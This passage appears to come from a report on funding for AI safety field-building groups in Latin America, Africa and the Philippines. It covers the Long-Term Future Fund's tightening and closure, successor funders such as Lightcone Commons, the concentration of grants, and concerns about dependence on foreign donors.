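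Neither person seems to have been running a national AI safety group. Effective altruist groups in Latin America cancelled outreach, but nobody has published a list of AI safety projects in poorer countries that lost funding. The two accounts mainly show why savings matter. A founder with a year's expenses saved can look for another funder, while one who supports her parents may have to take the first job she finds.

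Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 helping individual FTX grantees change careers, and supported some organisations separately. This helped people who already had grants, but people about to apply for their first grant now had to compete with many more applicants for less money.

Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund became harder to get after April 2023. The fund accepted 50% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023, excluding those it rejected at a glance (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Over the next 11 months the rate was 23.7%, and the number of grants fell from about 20 a month to about 13. In 2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that were good enough to fund (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). One applicant emailed twice in four months without getting a reply, and the fund later apologised.

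The LTFF raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because there was less money for this kind of work, and then several more times because it was short of cash itself. The standard peaked around September 2023, shortly before WhiteBox got its first LTFF grant. The fund had also become stricter about WhiteBox's specialism. A similar group in Nairobi with slightly less experienced founders might well have been rejected that autumn but funded two years earlier.

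### Who will fund a new group in late 2026

The LTFF closed in August 2026. The fund's outgoing lead writes in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund managers had more valuable things to do and that many other funders now make grants in AI safety. Grants to individuals and to work close to policy had also taken up a lot of time and created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. New groups in lower-resource countries often need these kinds of grants.

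Its replacement, described on EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, is always open to applications. Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project can apply, and field-building is eligible. Most grants are between $10,000 and $150,000, and each of WhiteBox's grants would have fallen within that range. EA Funds said in its launch announcement that the fund was starting with about $1 million and trying to raise much more. The initial sum would cover about ten grants the size of WhiteBox's second one. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page, the charity hasn't yet evaluated the new fund. EA Funds warned applicants to expect slow answers in the first few months.

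Most of the LTFF's remaining money is going through a new platform, Lightcone Commons. Evaluators rank the applications, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a deadline of 23 August for the first round, which was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million. More rounds should follow about every three months, and people can apply at any time. Individuals and organisations outside the United States are eligible. The charges are 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators, according to the announcement, *Lightcone Commons*.

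Coefficient Giving supports capacity building and is looking for founders who could launch new institutions, according to its *Navigating Transformative AI* page. This is more likely to suit an established group than a student club. A rapid grant or a Manifund listing is a more realistic size for a first course, though organisers should check that a scheme is still open. Manifund returns donors' money if a project doesn't reach its minimum, so a group should set a minimum that would be enough to start.

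Money may soon be much easier to find. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. Ransohoff expects much of the early money to be spent on making the arrival of advanced AI go well, and EA Funds thinks there will be too few organisations to use it. If that is right, a competent group in Accra that is a registered charity with two years of accounts will be in a strong position. But people were also optimistic about money in early 2022, so it would be unwise to hire staff based on a forecast.

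### How much Latin America has received

Open Philanthropy's records show that it recommended $1,420,817 in grants for AI safety in Latin America: $301,197 and then $652,465 for Condor Camp, $390,155 for the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, and $77,000 for AISAR. A 2026 estimate puts its support in the region much lower, at roughly $800,000 across a handful of grants.

The estimate probably missed Condor Camp's second grant, since the total without it is $768,352. Condor may have spent some of its money on its week in South Africa, but subtracting that camp's whole cost would still leave about $1.36 million. The total also excludes the $12,500 that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave to BAISH.

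How the money was divided matters more than the total. About 95% of the $1.42 million went to Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship, which have both closed. Buenos Aires, which now has the region's strongest community, received less than $100,000 from Open Philanthropy for AISAR and BAISH combined. Blaming the funder for not predicting this in 2023 would be unfair, since BAISH didn't exist then. But a funder that wants a community to last could put more of its money into groups still running after two years, and pay for their staff.

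### Fragility and foreign agendas

Critics of this dependence worry that a whole region's AI safety work could collapse if one American donor withdraws. WhiteBox is a partial example. About 91% of the roughly $169,000 it is known to have raised came from the LTFF, which no longer exists. WhiteBox had apparently stopped running fellowships before the fund closed, so the closure wasn't what ended them. But if Tan's former colleagues wanted to start again, they would have to persuade new funders.

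Having several funders helps less than it seems to, because some share donors. Open Philanthropy matched donations to the LTFF at two to one. Its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, also donated to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient Giving turns down an organiser who then applies to Lightcone Commons, the organiser may be asking for the same person's money, though different people will judge the application.

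The other complaint is that foreign money brings a foreign agenda. There is some evidence for this in the ILINA Program's funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a fellowship for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. Its grant record describes the subject as effective altruism and longtermism, terms a Kenyan law faculty would be unlikely to choose. ILINA's 2026 Manifund application also mentions only existential and other global catastrophic risks.

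Yet ILINA's research list for the same year also covers present harms such as surveillance. Either the donors don't mind or they don't look closely at individual projects. So the funding seems to affect how the programme describes itself more than what its fellows can study. It probably has a stronger effect on which groups get started. Someone in Kampala who wants to train people to audit lending apps has little reason to apply to a fund focused mainly on preventing catastrophes, and a group that never starts won't appear in grant records.

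Foreign funding becomes more sensitive when a group moves into politics. With the larger sum, BAISH would start planning a think tank to advise Argentine politicians and do its own governance research. An opponent could easily present this as Californian donors paying to influence Argentina's laws. BAISH could reduce the risk by publishing a list of its funders and raising at least a small share of the money for this work in Argentina.

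The next wave of donations may create a new conflict of interest. *Closing the LTFF* mentions billions of dollars in charitable capital from employees of AI companies. If a group in Cape Town tests a company's model while shareholders in that company fund its salaries, readers will reasonably ask whether the group would publish a damaging result.

Defenders of foreign funding reply that the groups would not exist without it, because no local funder would pay. They seem mostly right about salaries. No Philippine foundation appears in WhiteBox's accounts, and the clearest local donors in Argentina are BAISH's own directors. Refusing American money would probably have left Manila with a reading group rather than an independent movement.

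### Universities, governments and free rooms

The most promising university-based examples also run on foreign money, although universities seem a natural alternative because they already employ supervisors and own buildings. The University of Buenos Aires provides AISAR's mentors, but Open Philanthropy funded the scholarships. AI4D lists Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as the backers of the African Hub at the University of Cape Town, but doesn't give a sum.

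Aid money at least comes from funders with different priorities. The hub talks about human rights, harm to consumers and African leadership, and nobody had to present it as a way to prevent extinction. But aid agencies depend on governments that change and budgets that shrink, so the hub isn't obviously safer than a group with a private donor. Agencies also mostly want an established institution to sign the contract, so a student club in Lusaka would have to find a professor willing to apply on its behalf.

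Britain also funded AI Safety South Africa's largest grant, through its AI Security Institute. That money is for a defined piece of research, so it can pay a researcher but probably not someone to run a beginners' course. The group had Open Philanthropy's general support for that kind of work. This mixture looks more secure than WhiteBox's, because if either funder leaves, the work supported by the other has a chance of surviving.

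Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also funds AI safety research. It would give a university team another place to apply, but it is a foreign funder, like Coefficient Giving, and is unlikely to fund a reading group.

The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico offer local funding for AI research in general, but none appears to have a programme specifically for safety. Larger sums are available for AI that governments see as a matter of sovereignty. CAF, the regional development bank, and Amazon's cloud business both supported Chile's LatamGPT, which doesn't seem to have published any systematic safety tests. A safety group in Santiago could offer to test it. The model's backers have an interest in avoiding an embarrassing failure, so they might pay for testing sooner than for a course on the risk of losing control of AI.

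Free rooms are the easiest local help to get, as the hackathons in Santiago and Mexico showed. They give a university or public library some stake in the group, but they don't replace a salary. WhiteBox spent 71% of its first Manifund money on staff, and the rest had to cover a retreat, food and a room for its sessions.

Foreign donors could also let local people make some of the funding decisions. In May 2023 the LTFF gave an unnamed effective altruism group $10,000 to make small, urgent grants that people on the spot were better placed to judge. A similar budget in Nairobi, held by two or three people who know the local universities, could pay for several first courses without each organiser having to persuade a funder in California. The money would still be American, but Kenyan students could explain their ideas to someone in the same city.
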